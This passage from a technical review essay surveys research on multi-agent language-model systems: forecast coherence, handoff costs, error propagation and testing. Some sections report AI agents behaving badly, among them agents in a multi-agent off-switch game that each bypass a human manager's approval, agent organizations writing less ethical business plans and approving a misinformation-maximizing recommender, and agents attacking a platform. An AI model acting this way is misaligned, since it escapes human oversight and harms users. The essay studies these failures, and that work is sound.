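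The main test used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Kotawala took 469 groups of logically linked questions and randomly assigned each question to one of the models. Doing this four times per group gave 1,876 cases. Each model's own forecasts were coherent across the whole group, so any residual came from combining forecasts from different models.

| Relation between the questions | Cases with a residual above zero |
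|---|---|
| Exactly one outcome happens | 94% |
| One is the negation of the other | 66% |
| One is "A or B" | 43% |
| One is "A and B" | 33% |

Differences between models explain only part of this. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, 22% to 60% of the average residual remained, depending on the relation. Stronger models made the residuals smaller but no less common. With a group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average residual in the exactly-one-outcome cases fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8% of those cases still had one.

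Kotawala then compared ways to fix the forecasts. On 30 groups of exclusive outcomes, giving the specialists web search results raised the average residual from 0.260 to 0.283, while telling them how the outcomes were related lowered it to 0.066. On 100 groups, a language model that merged the forecasts lowered the residual from 0.214 to 0.028. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent set took about a millisecond and removed the residual except for rounding error. Kotawala notes that the comparison favors this geometric repair because the software received the constraints explicitly, while the models had to infer them from text. A frontier reasoning model that could consult the specialists repeatedly also left no residual in 200 trials, but it used about 6.7 calls per question instead of one.

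If the true probabilities satisfy the constraints, moving to the nearest coherent list can't increase the squared error. When forecasts were scored against what happened, the repair improved them for three of the four relations and made no clear difference for "A or B". The gain for a simulated bettor almost disappeared if the bettor's own rule already corrected incoherent odds. The repair also requires someone to declare the constraints. In a free-form conversation between agents, software would first have to identify which claims are logically linked, and Kotawala leaves that problem open.

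### Agents that wait alone and act together

Agents in a team may also react to what they expect one another to do. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee and stop it. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. The action is worth u to both the human and the agent, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting has value because the human knows u, which the agent doesn't, and will probably stop a harmful action.

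Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended the idea to two agents that can each ask a human for supervision. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that are corrigible alone remain so together. They let the human make mistakes, and a parameter β sets how erratic the human is. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait exactly when

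|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent that is very sure of its action, or that thinks the human is unreliable, doesn't wait. When σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can approve or stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and the joint value is 0.4 u₁ + 0.6 u₂. Each cell gives the value agent 1 expects, then the value agent 2 expects.

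| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to wait, because waiting has an expected value of 0.49 and launching has 0.48. Agrawal and colleagues call this individual corrigibility. But if both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, because that prevents the manager from running only campaign 2, which agent 1 thinks is bad. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching, which raises its expected value from 0.03 to 0.10. Both agents therefore bypass the manager in the only pure Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone.

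Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility does carry over to the group when the joint value is simply u₁ + u₂. Whatever the other agent does then adds the same amount to all three of an agent's options, so its preference for waiting doesn't change. For other joint values, they derive a rule based on the agent's marginal contribution. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's launch changes the value by

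z = 0.4 u₁ + 0.6 u₂ − u₂ = 0.4 u₁ − 0.4 u₂

Agent 1 waits only if its belief about z passes the single-agent test. Here z has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit is 0.16 and agent 1 launches.

The paper describes the additive case as a knife-edge. That is fair as a warning about guarantees, but how easily corrigibility fails depends on how near the agents are to their limits. In the example, 0.48 is very close to 0.5. If each agent expected 0.1 from its own campaign and −0.1 from the other's, neither would respond to a launch by launching. The agents in the model also choose simultaneously, can't communicate and maximize expected value exactly. The model shows that group corrigibility has to be argued for separately, but it includes no measurements of language models.

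### The same model alone and in an organization

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an organization of agents running the same language model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan for a situation based on a real US enforcement action, such as one over discriminatory lending. In the organization, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them.

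The other two tasks went to a software team whose agents approved one another's code. One was a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and the other was a policy for treating sepsis in which saving money could mean missing cases.

For the consultancy, another language model scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on business goals, but their ethics scores were 2.92 points lower on average. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals scored well on ethics. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also rated the organizations lower, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72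 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shen and colleagues identify two causes from reading the transcripts. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, did them without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Agents that raised concerns often had no effect, because other agents ignored them and later left them out of emails. In one run of the news task, a reviewer approved a plan to maximize misinformation even though it had built a more balanced algorithm. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and colleagues didn't test it by giving every agent the full problem.

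The newer Opus 4.5 narrowed the gap on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows the organization's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation both alone and in a team, so the gap between the two stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 mini's organizations often failed to send correctly formatted emails. These results show that a team can behave worse than its model does alone. But all five models date from 2025, and Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results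 don't support a general estimate of how often this happens.

The study also doesn't compare a whole system with its tested parts. An agent with a specialist's prompt and a partial view of the task has a different kernel from the single agent, even though both run the same model. The model's behavior on the full task failed to carry over to the multi-agent system.

### Testing parts on the inputs they will get

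Supporters of prediction can reply that these results are a reason to test the parts better, on inputs that the pipeline really produces. REPA's measurements are already made this way. The reply is right about the agent with the rare bad input. That agent fails once in 100 tests on the upstream agent's real messages, so 300 tests give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With the original test cases, the same chance would take about 600,000 tests. The tester has to repeat the tests whenever the upstream agent changes.

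The reply also helps with the advertising agents, because Agrawal and colleagues define individual corrigibility by testing each agent only with the other switched off. A test in which the other agent launches would expose the problem. But to choose that test, someone has to predict what the other agent will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do.

Kotawala's specialists are a harder case because each already receives exactly the question the system sends it, and each answer may be reasonable. The fault appears only when someone adds the answers up, so the test has to include the constraint. The corresponding test for Spera's agents checks their pooled capabilities.

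Averages for separate agents can hide a joint fault even when all the inputs are realistic. Suppose two agents each pay 10% of the invoices they receive, and the company loses money only when both pay the same one. If they decide independently, this happens to 1% of invoices. If the same feature of an invoice prompts both to pay, it happens to 10%. Each agent's payment rate is 10% in both cases, so a tester has to give both agents the same invoices and compare their decisions on each one.

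In the consultancy, testing the agent that writes the final proposal on its real inputs would reveal the bad proposals. But those inputs are the emails that all the other agents write, so collecting them means running nearly the whole organization, which takes about as much work as testing the whole pipeline. The test is still useful for repairs, since a developer can save the emails and try several versions of the last agent on them.

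Saved inputs are less reliable if agents reply to one another, because a new version of an agent may send a different first message and get replies that don't match the saved ones. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, makes a similar point about groups such as the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A test of one agent might in theory bring out the same bad behavior, but it can't show how the group would develop.

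## When a fresh context is worth the loss at a handoff

This testing is unnecessary if a single agent does the whole job, so designers first have to decide whether a task is worth dividing. The first two views lead to opposite answers. By the data processing inequality, a handoff can't add information, so it is at best harmless. But the agent that receives the message starts with a short context, and language models often make fewer mistakes when they have less to read. In October 2026, Anchan and Sen combined these two effects in a model of how long a task has to be before it is worth dividing.

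### The crossover depth

The model treats a task as a chain of L steps that must all succeed. An agent whose context contains c tokens fails a step with probability ε(c). Anchan and Sen convert each probability into a loss, because losses can be added up where probabilities would have to be multiplied:

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

If the losses total G, the task succeeds with probability e^(−G). A small loss nearly equals the failure rate, so a loss of 0.02 means about 2% of attempts fail.

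A single agent keeps everything it has read. Its context starts with a task description of c₀ tokens and grows by k tokens at each step. If a new agent takes over at every step, it reads only the task description, a summary of s tokens and the material for its own step. At step t, the single agent's extra loss from its longer context is

a_t = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

Anchan and Sen call this the attention tax. Each handoff also loses h, the value of whatever the summary leaves out. Dividing the work is better if the attention taxes from step 2 to step L total more than (L − 1) × h.

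If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, there is no attention tax, and dividing a task never helps, however long it is, as the sceptics conclude. If the tax grows until it exceeds h, there is a single crossover depth, and division helps on every task at least that long.

In the paper's example, which uses illustrative numbers, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The loss per step is g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c, where c is the context length in tokens. A fresh agent therefore fails about 1% of the time, while a single agent working without handoffs fails 5% of the time on the 22nd transaction and 19% on the 100th. Each handoff adds a loss of 0.02.

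The attention tax first exceeds the loss from a handoff at the 12th transaction, where the tax is 0.0205. Division is still behind overall at that point, because each of the ten earlier handoffs lost more than it saved. It catches up only when the ledger has 22 transactions.

Handing off after every transaction is too frequent. If λ is the increase in loss per token of context, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h / (λk)), which is 4.5 here. With a new agent every five transactions, splitting the work beats using a single agent even on ledgers as short as eight transactions. The table gives the probability that every transaction is correct.

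| Transactions | One agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 55.5% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

MAKER could afford a handoff at every move because its h was almost zero.

The benefit in this model comes from the fresh context, and Anchan and Sen point out that it doesn't require a second agent. A single agent that summarizes its work, clears its context and continues from the summary incurs the same loss and gets the same benefit.

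### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight LLM from OpenAI. The LLM had to track the running balance of an account, and some transactions referred to earlier ones. For example, a transaction releasing a hold gave only the hold's ID, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. In the divided system, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

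The prediction needed two measurements. The first was the failure rate at each context length, which came from the single agent's runs. It rose from 2.1% per step below 2,000 tokens to 68% between 36,000 and 45,000. (These figures leave out percentage fees, because once the balance is wrong, every later fee is wrong too.)

The second was h, the loss at a handoff. On each of 100 ledgers, an agent processed twelve transactions, and the model then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once starting from a note. It failed 5.2% of steps in the same conversation and 2.0% from the note. Judging by the measured failure rates, the shorter context should have reduced failures slightly more than that. The shortfall, plus a small allowance for notes that give the wrong balance, gives an estimate of 0.036 for h.

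Anchan and Sen used these inputs to calculate a crossover at depth 10. They ran both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths. They counted a run as a success if every non-fee change to the balance was right and every note passed on the balance correctly.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
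| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided system outperformed the single agent at all three depths, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points. It also did better when success required an exactly correct final balance, by 64% to 49% at depth 20 and 10% to 0% at depth 100. The divided system wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent at depth 20. At depth 100, it wrote about the same number and read a tenth as many.

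Only the divided system's predictions test the model, because the single agent's failure rates came from the same runs that its predictions are compared with. Even for the divided system, Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation after all the runs were complete. The loss at a handoff is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, and the interval for the crossover is 6 to 27. The experiment supports the prediction that the divided system does better on long ledgers, but it doesn't locate the crossover, because Anchan and Sen ran no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions.

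It also covers only one task and one small model. A model that handles long contexts better would reach the crossover later, possibly beyond the length of any task a designer cares about.

An earlier pilot with the same model shows that the result can depend on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the instructions and an arithmetic problem. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 5.5% with no added text to 6.0% with the most. But in 51 of the responses with the most added text (25.5%), the model left out the answer line that the instructions asked for, which it never did with no added text. The number was still right in 47 of those 51 responses. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might fix this with less work than dividing the task.

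### A short message removes clutter as well as evidence

Anchan and Sen treat the cost of a handoff as one measured number. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, published in July, look at what the message leaves out. They use the information bottleneck, a method from information theory for deciding how far to compress a signal when only some of it matters. Let M be the sender's whole context and m the message. Their measure of the gain from sending m instead of M is

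gain = H(M | m) − β × Δ(m)

H(M | m) is the information in the context that the message leaves out, which counts as a benefit because the next agent has less to sort through. Δ(m) is the part of that information the agent needed. The weight β reflects how well the agent can use a long context, and Yu and colleagues assume it is higher for stronger models.

Suppose a message omits 400 bits, 3 of which the next agent needed. The message helps a weak model with β = 100, because the gain is 400 − 3 × 100 = 100, but it harms a strong model with β = 200, because the gain is 400 − 3 × 200 = −200.

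The formula follows from how the paper defines the gain, so it is useful for thinking about the trade-off, but evidence that real models behave this way has to come from the experiments. Nobody has measured β, and the formula treats irrelevant text the same whether it misleads the reader or is easy to ignore. It also implies that sending no message is best if β is low enough.

Those experiments compared two systems that worked through the same list of subtasks. In one, every step had access to everything written so far. In the other, each agent saw only its own subtask and a short message from the previous agent. The table shows how many points the short messages added or took away.

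| Task | What the message has to contain | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch | Almost nothing, as the searches are separate | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, local checks | Little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop | Product details and prices | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, whole-trip constraints | Details of the whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
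| WorkBench (office tasks) | Exact IDs, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The pattern mostly fits. Short messages helped all three models when little information had to be passed on, and the strongest model lost the most where the parts of a plan had to fit together. Yu and colleagues used the structure of the task to judge how much each message had to contain, but did not measure it.

The comparison also somewhat favors the short messages, because a single agent often does worse when it has to follow a list of subtasks it didn't write. In a separate test on ALFWorld, imposing such a list on Qwen3.5-27B in one shared context lowered its success rate from 90.3% to 70.9%. With that model, an ordinary single agent outscored the team, 90.3% to 89.5%, so the 2.3-point gain in the table disappears. With Qwen2.5-7B, the team still led, 54.5% to 36.6%.

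Rizvi-Martel and colleagues offer a more rigorous way to tell which tasks need long messages. They proved how much communication agents need when each holds one part of a long input. When the task is to look up a single fact, only the agent that has it needs to report, so the amount of communication stays constant however long the input is. Following a chain of k linked facts spread across agents requires communication that grows in proportion to k, and in the worst case adding agents doesn't shorten the work. A designer can expect short handoffs to be enough for looking up a fact, but not for following a long chain.

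### Passing a message along several agents

The loss at a handoff also depends on who writes the message and in what form. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) passed short project briefs through six agents in a row. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a job or when it was due. Every agent saw only the previous message and had to restate the whole brief in the same format. A strong model then answered twelve questions from each message.

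When the agents ran on a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. Asking each agent to analyze the brief before passing it on made the messages 24% to 53% longer but changed the final score by less than half a point. Ao and colleagues, by contrast, found a collapse in their chain of five agents. Zeng's explanation is that agents in pipelines like that one have to transform the content, whereas the agents in this test only had to restate it.

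With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, format mattered much more. The best format was ordinary prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. It preserved 96.2% of the facts after the first handoff and 81.7% after the sixth. JSON with six fixed headings preserved only 80.0% after the first handoff but lost just 4.7 points over the next five. Free prose without the instruction lost 21.8 points over the same five. If these trends continued, JSON would overtake the careful prose after nine or ten handoffs, so the best format for a weak model may depend on the length of the chain.

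No format corrected errors. In chains run on the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. The wrong name was still there after the sixth handoff in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The agents had no way to notice the error because nothing else in the brief revealed the right name.

In the second relay experiment, the middle agent had to change the text. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* tested its Collector, Evaluator and Decider on 50 political claims, ten for each of five ratings from "pants on fire" to "mostly true". The Evaluator looked for problems in the Collector's report. With gpt-4.1-mini, the Decider rated 90% of the claims "half true" or "barely true" and none "mostly true". A single agent spread its ratings more widely.

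To find where the distinctions disappeared, *Semantic Register Compression* turns each text into a vector and measures the distance between the average vectors for different ratings. The Collector left this distance almost unchanged, while the Evaluator reduced it by 10.3%. The reduction was 28.2% for movie reviews and 9.1% for descriptions of emergency patients. (The first version of the paper gave 41.7% for the political claims, a figure inflated by the use of Italian prompts with English text.)

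But this distance doesn't reliably show whether the ratings are right. An Evaluator that looked for signs of *credibility* increased the distance by 45%, and the Decider then favored "mostly true" and "true". In both cases the final ratings leaned in the direction of the Evaluator's instructions. The Decider couldn't correct for this because it never saw the claim. An obvious remedy is to give it the claim as well, as MARC v1 does with the user's input.

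### A coordinator who can reread the sources

If an agent can go back to the source, leaving something out of a message slows it down but need not cause a wrong answer. The October 2026 version of Ao and colleagues' paper studies this case. A specialist reads each record and sends a short report, and a coordinator may then reread records before completing a plan. The reports are always accurate, so they differ only in how much work they leave for the coordinator.

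In the paper's example, a service center has twelve appointments but the regular capacity for only eleven. Each appointment may also have an outside provider, named in that appointment's record. The coordinator needs to identify just one such provider. A specialist can answer one of two yes-or-no questions:

- Is one particular provider available for this appointment?
- Is any provider available for this appointment?

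A yes to the first question identifies a provider, so the coordinator can finish at once, but a no leaves open whether another provider is available. After a yes to the second question, the coordinator still has no name but can tell which record to read. If all twelve specialists answer no to the second question, the coordinator can conclude, without reading any records, that no plan will work.

Suppose that each appointment has no outside provider 40% of the time, and that its most likely provider is available 10% of the time. Ao and colleagues' formula then gives the average number of records the coordinator has to reread:

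| What the specialists answer | Records reread on average |
|---|---|
| All twelve answer the first question | 0.51 |
| All twelve answer the second question | 1.00 |
| Ten answer the first and two the second | 0.39 |

The mixture is best even though all twelve specialists have the same job. Ten of them often settle the matter immediately, and when they don't, the other two usually point to a record that will.

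Choosing the reports that most often let the coordinator finish without rereading can leave it with many more records to read on average. In a larger case there are 100 appointments, each with a 10% chance of having an outside provider, who is equally likely to be any of 100 people. If every specialist answers the first question, the coordinator can finish without rereading 9.5% of the time but has to read 9.1 records on average. If every specialist answers the second, the coordinator almost never finishes without rereading, but it never has to read more than one record. Ao and colleagues prove that this gap grows without limit as the number of appointments rises.

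In a test with language agents on 24 small scheduling problems, all the plans were correct. The coordinator reread an average of 1.46 records when every specialist answered the first question, 1.58 when every specialist answered the second, and 1.00 with the best mixture. In another test, an agent planned eight assignments from the reports alone and got five right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer who could reread the records got all eight. The first reviewer couldn't improve on the original plans because they were already the best that the reports allowed.

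These tests are small, and they assume that the records don't change and that the reports are true. A coordinator also has to detect when it needs to reread. It did so every time in these tests, where the gaps in the reports were explicit, but a fluent summary may leave something out without any indication.

### The broad comparisons

The experiments so far each isolate one mechanism. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of Google Research's scaling study, instead compares complete systems. It covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget for single agents and teams. The table shows two of the four team designs. In one, a coordinator assigns and checks the work. In the other, the agents work independently and the system simply joins their outputs.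 The changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Team with a coordinator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
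| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Over all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did better on the financial questions because these split naturally into separate research on news, company filings and operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In Anchan and Sen's terms, such a task is probably too short for the benefit of fresh contexts to outweigh the loss at the handoffs.

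Kim and colleagues found that the single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. When that score was above about 45%, adding agents usually didn't help. This rule was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each score there is based on only 20 tasks. One exception is WorkBench, where the single agent averaged 62.9% but a team whose agents debated with one another scored 5.6% higher. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal principle.

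The full statistical model correctly predicts the best design for 87% of held-out configurations but explains only 37% of the variation in scores. A simpler model, using just the strength of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. Detailed measurements of how the agents coordinate therefore add little to a forecast of the score. All the language models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones will score above 45% alone on more of these benchmarks, so if the rule holds, teams will help on fewer of them.

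Google Research reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text in the agents' logs. The failure rates were much closer together, at 63% for independent agents, 54% for teams with a coordinator and 53% for single agents. Once the statistical model included the other measurements, amplification had no significant effect on its own, but it did matter in combination with the single agent's score. The figure of 17.2 also doesn't apply to systems that vote, because nothing in the independent design compared the agents' answers.

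These averages come from a few standard designs, and a division made for a particular task can do much better. In the task Jwalapuram and colleagues used for their comparison, investors' transactions are buried in long tables of prices, according to Anchan and Sen. An expert assigned two agents to each investor, one to extract the relevant figures and one to do the calculations, and used ordinary code to control the order of work. With this design, GPT-5 scored 39.5 points higher than with repeated sampling, while the cost rose only from $478 to $555. The automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much as repeated sampling.

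The same expert design raised GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1 to 36.1 but GPT-4o only from 22.1 to 22.6. This reverses the pattern in Yu and colleagues' experiments, where weaker models usually gained more. Anchan and Sen's model can account for it. Dividing a task removes only the errors that a long context causes, so it does little for a model that often fails even on a short one. If a fresh agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds in only 0.6% of runs, even if the handoffs lose no information. GPT-5 could apparently do each investor's part reliably but not the whole table at once, which is when a fresh context helps most.

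## Whether errors build up or fade along the chain

The 0.6% figure comes from the product rule, which engineers call Lusser's law. Under this rule, if each of n agents succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p to the power n. An O'Reilly article for developers uses it to warn that ten agents, each 98% reliable, make a system that is only 81.7% reliable.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around. The longest task that an agent can finish with probability s has about H steps, where

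H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about an even chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. Raising that accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, gives it the same chance on a task about ten times as long, at 693 steps.

Both calculations assume that every step has the same success rate, that steps are independent and that nothing ever corrects an error. The independence assumption is unnecessary if each agent's success rate is measured only in runs where every earlier agent was right. By the chain rule of probability, the product of those n rates is exactly the chance that all n agents are right. If each rate comes from a separate test, the product can be wrong. It will be too low, for example, if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks.

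The assumption of no recovery reduces the product's accuracy more. With agents A, B and C, the product left out only three successful runs in a hundred, but in a longer chain it can leave out most of the successful runs.

### A chain with recovery

Label each message right or wrong, and give every agent the same two probabilities. After a right message, an agent makes an error with probability e. After a wrong one, it produces a right message with probability r, its recovery probability. If sₙ is the probability that the message is right after n agents, then

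sₙ₊₁ = (1 − e) × sₙ + r × (1 − sₙ)

The first term covers right messages that stay right, and the second covers wrong messages that the next agent corrects. The success rate stops changing when new errors and corrections balance, so that e × s = r × (1 − s). This gives the limit

s* = r / (e + r)

Subtracting s* from both sides of the first equation shows how fast the chain approaches it:

sₙ − s* = (1 − e − r)ⁿ × (s₀ − s*)

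With e = 0.05 and r = 0.20, the probability that the message is correct approaches a limit of 0.80, and each agent removes a quarter of the remaining gap. The table shows this probability for a chain that starts from a correct message and has an error rate of 0.05.

| Agents | No recovery (product rule) | r = 0.05 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
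| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The limit depends only on the ratio of r to e. Halving the error rate to 0.025 or doubling the recovery probability to 0.40 raises the limit to 0.89. A designer who can't make the agents more accurate may get the same benefit by making them better at noticing errors.

The O'Reilly article recommends a check after every agent. If the check catches and repairs a failure with probability v, each agent's success rate rises from p to p + (1 − p) × v. With p = 0.98 and v = 0.9, a chain of ten agents succeeds 98.0% of the time instead of 81.7%. The check lowers e but leaves r at zero, so an error that gets past the check right after it is never corrected.

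The chain with recovery also has a weakness, because it assumes that every error has the same recovery probability. Suppose that one new error in ten is permanent because no later agent can detect it, and the other nine have r = 0.20. A test on new errors would give an average recovery probability of 0.18, and the formula would then predict a long-run success rate of 0.78. But the actual success rate is 0.75 after 20 agents and 0.54 after 100, and it keeps falling towards zero.

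### How much of the beginning reaches the end

The factor 1 − e − r is a simple case of the contraction coefficient, the largest difference that a change of input can make to an agent's output distribution. For a kernel K it is

τ(K) = max over x₁ and x₂ of ½ × Σ_y |K(y | x₁) − K(y | x₂)|

The coefficient is 0 if the agent ignores its input, and 1 if some pair of inputs can never lead to the same output. When two agents run in sequence, their combined coefficient is at most the product of their individual coefficients. If there are only two states, such as right and wrong, it equals the product.

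In the three-agent example, B is right with probability 0.95 after a right message and 0.20 after a wrong one, so its coefficient is 0.75. For C the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, which gives 0.85. The product is 0.64. Whether A is right or wrong therefore shifts the final success rate by 0.64, from 0.27 to 0.91. An improvement in A reaches the user at the same discount, so raising A's success rate from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 3.2 points at the end. (The response values in REPA have a similar role, but they describe how much content changes.)

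With a coefficient of 0.75, the first message has almost no influence after 20 agents. The final success rate is 0.801 if that message was right and 0.797 if it was wrong. Correct information from upstream is lost along with the errors. If the twentieth agent is still right 80% of the time, it must be getting its information from somewhere else, such as the original task, a tool or what the model learned in training.

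So r can't be high in a strict relay of facts that exist nowhere else. In Zeng's project briefs, for example, an inserted error usually survived every later handoff.

The coefficient is less useful for whole texts than for labels. An agent that copies its input has a coefficient of 1, and so does one that always stays on the topic of its input, because two messages on different topics never produce the same reply. If every agent in the chain is like this, the product of their coefficients is also 1, so it doesn't guarantee that an error will fade.

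### Wrong figures in a financial report

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces wrong numbers through a pipeline of four agents. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer writes a short report from these, and a Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Only the Researcher sees the filings. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output, shifting monetary amounts by 15% to 40%. In their example, costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the Reviewer approves the result.

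Errors became harder to find as they moved down the chain. GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the Researcher's output and 50.9% in the Reviewer's. A program that compared numbers with reference data flagged 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively. Singh and Pawar attribute the drop to the change from raw figures to conclusions drawn from them, which are harder to compare with a source.

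Singh and Pawar model the process as a Markov chain with four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. To get its probabilities, they ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with an automatic check, or gate, at each of the three handoffs. The escape rate, which is the share of errors that a gate didn't flag, was 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. The product of these rates predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, but 16.2% of the altered figures were in the final reports. They attribute the difference to gates missing numbers in unusual formats.

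The gates' results point to a bigger problem with the model. If errors had escaped each gate independently, 10.6% would have passed all three, but 23.1% did. The first gate caught 75.4% of all errors, and the other two together added only 1.5 percentage points. They caught about 6% of the errors the first gate missed, whereas independent gates would have caught 57%. Errors that escaped the first gate nearly always escaped the other two, much like the permanent errors in the earlier example.

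The escape rates also don't show how hard errors are to detect in prose, because each is a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. Only about a quarter of the altered figures remained after the Writer had finished, so even a perfect check at that point would have had an escape rate of about three-quarters. The third gate flagged 10.7% of the original total, which is more than two-fifths of the errors that remained.

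The counts of what reached the user are easier to interpret:

| Pipeline | Altered figures in the final report | Reports with none |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| A gate at each handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Early checks clearly worked. The comparison with a check at the end is less fair, because nothing could correct the errors that check flagged. A late check that sends the report back for revision might do much better.

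Even without checks, about four in ten of the errors disappeared, most of them at the Writer. The altered figures were present in 92.2% of cases after the Analyst and 65.9% after the Writer. The Writer has no filings to consult, so it probably dropped many of them, along with correct figures, while condensing the analysis. In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the wrong figure also disappeared without the correct one replacing it.

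### Agents that see the question again

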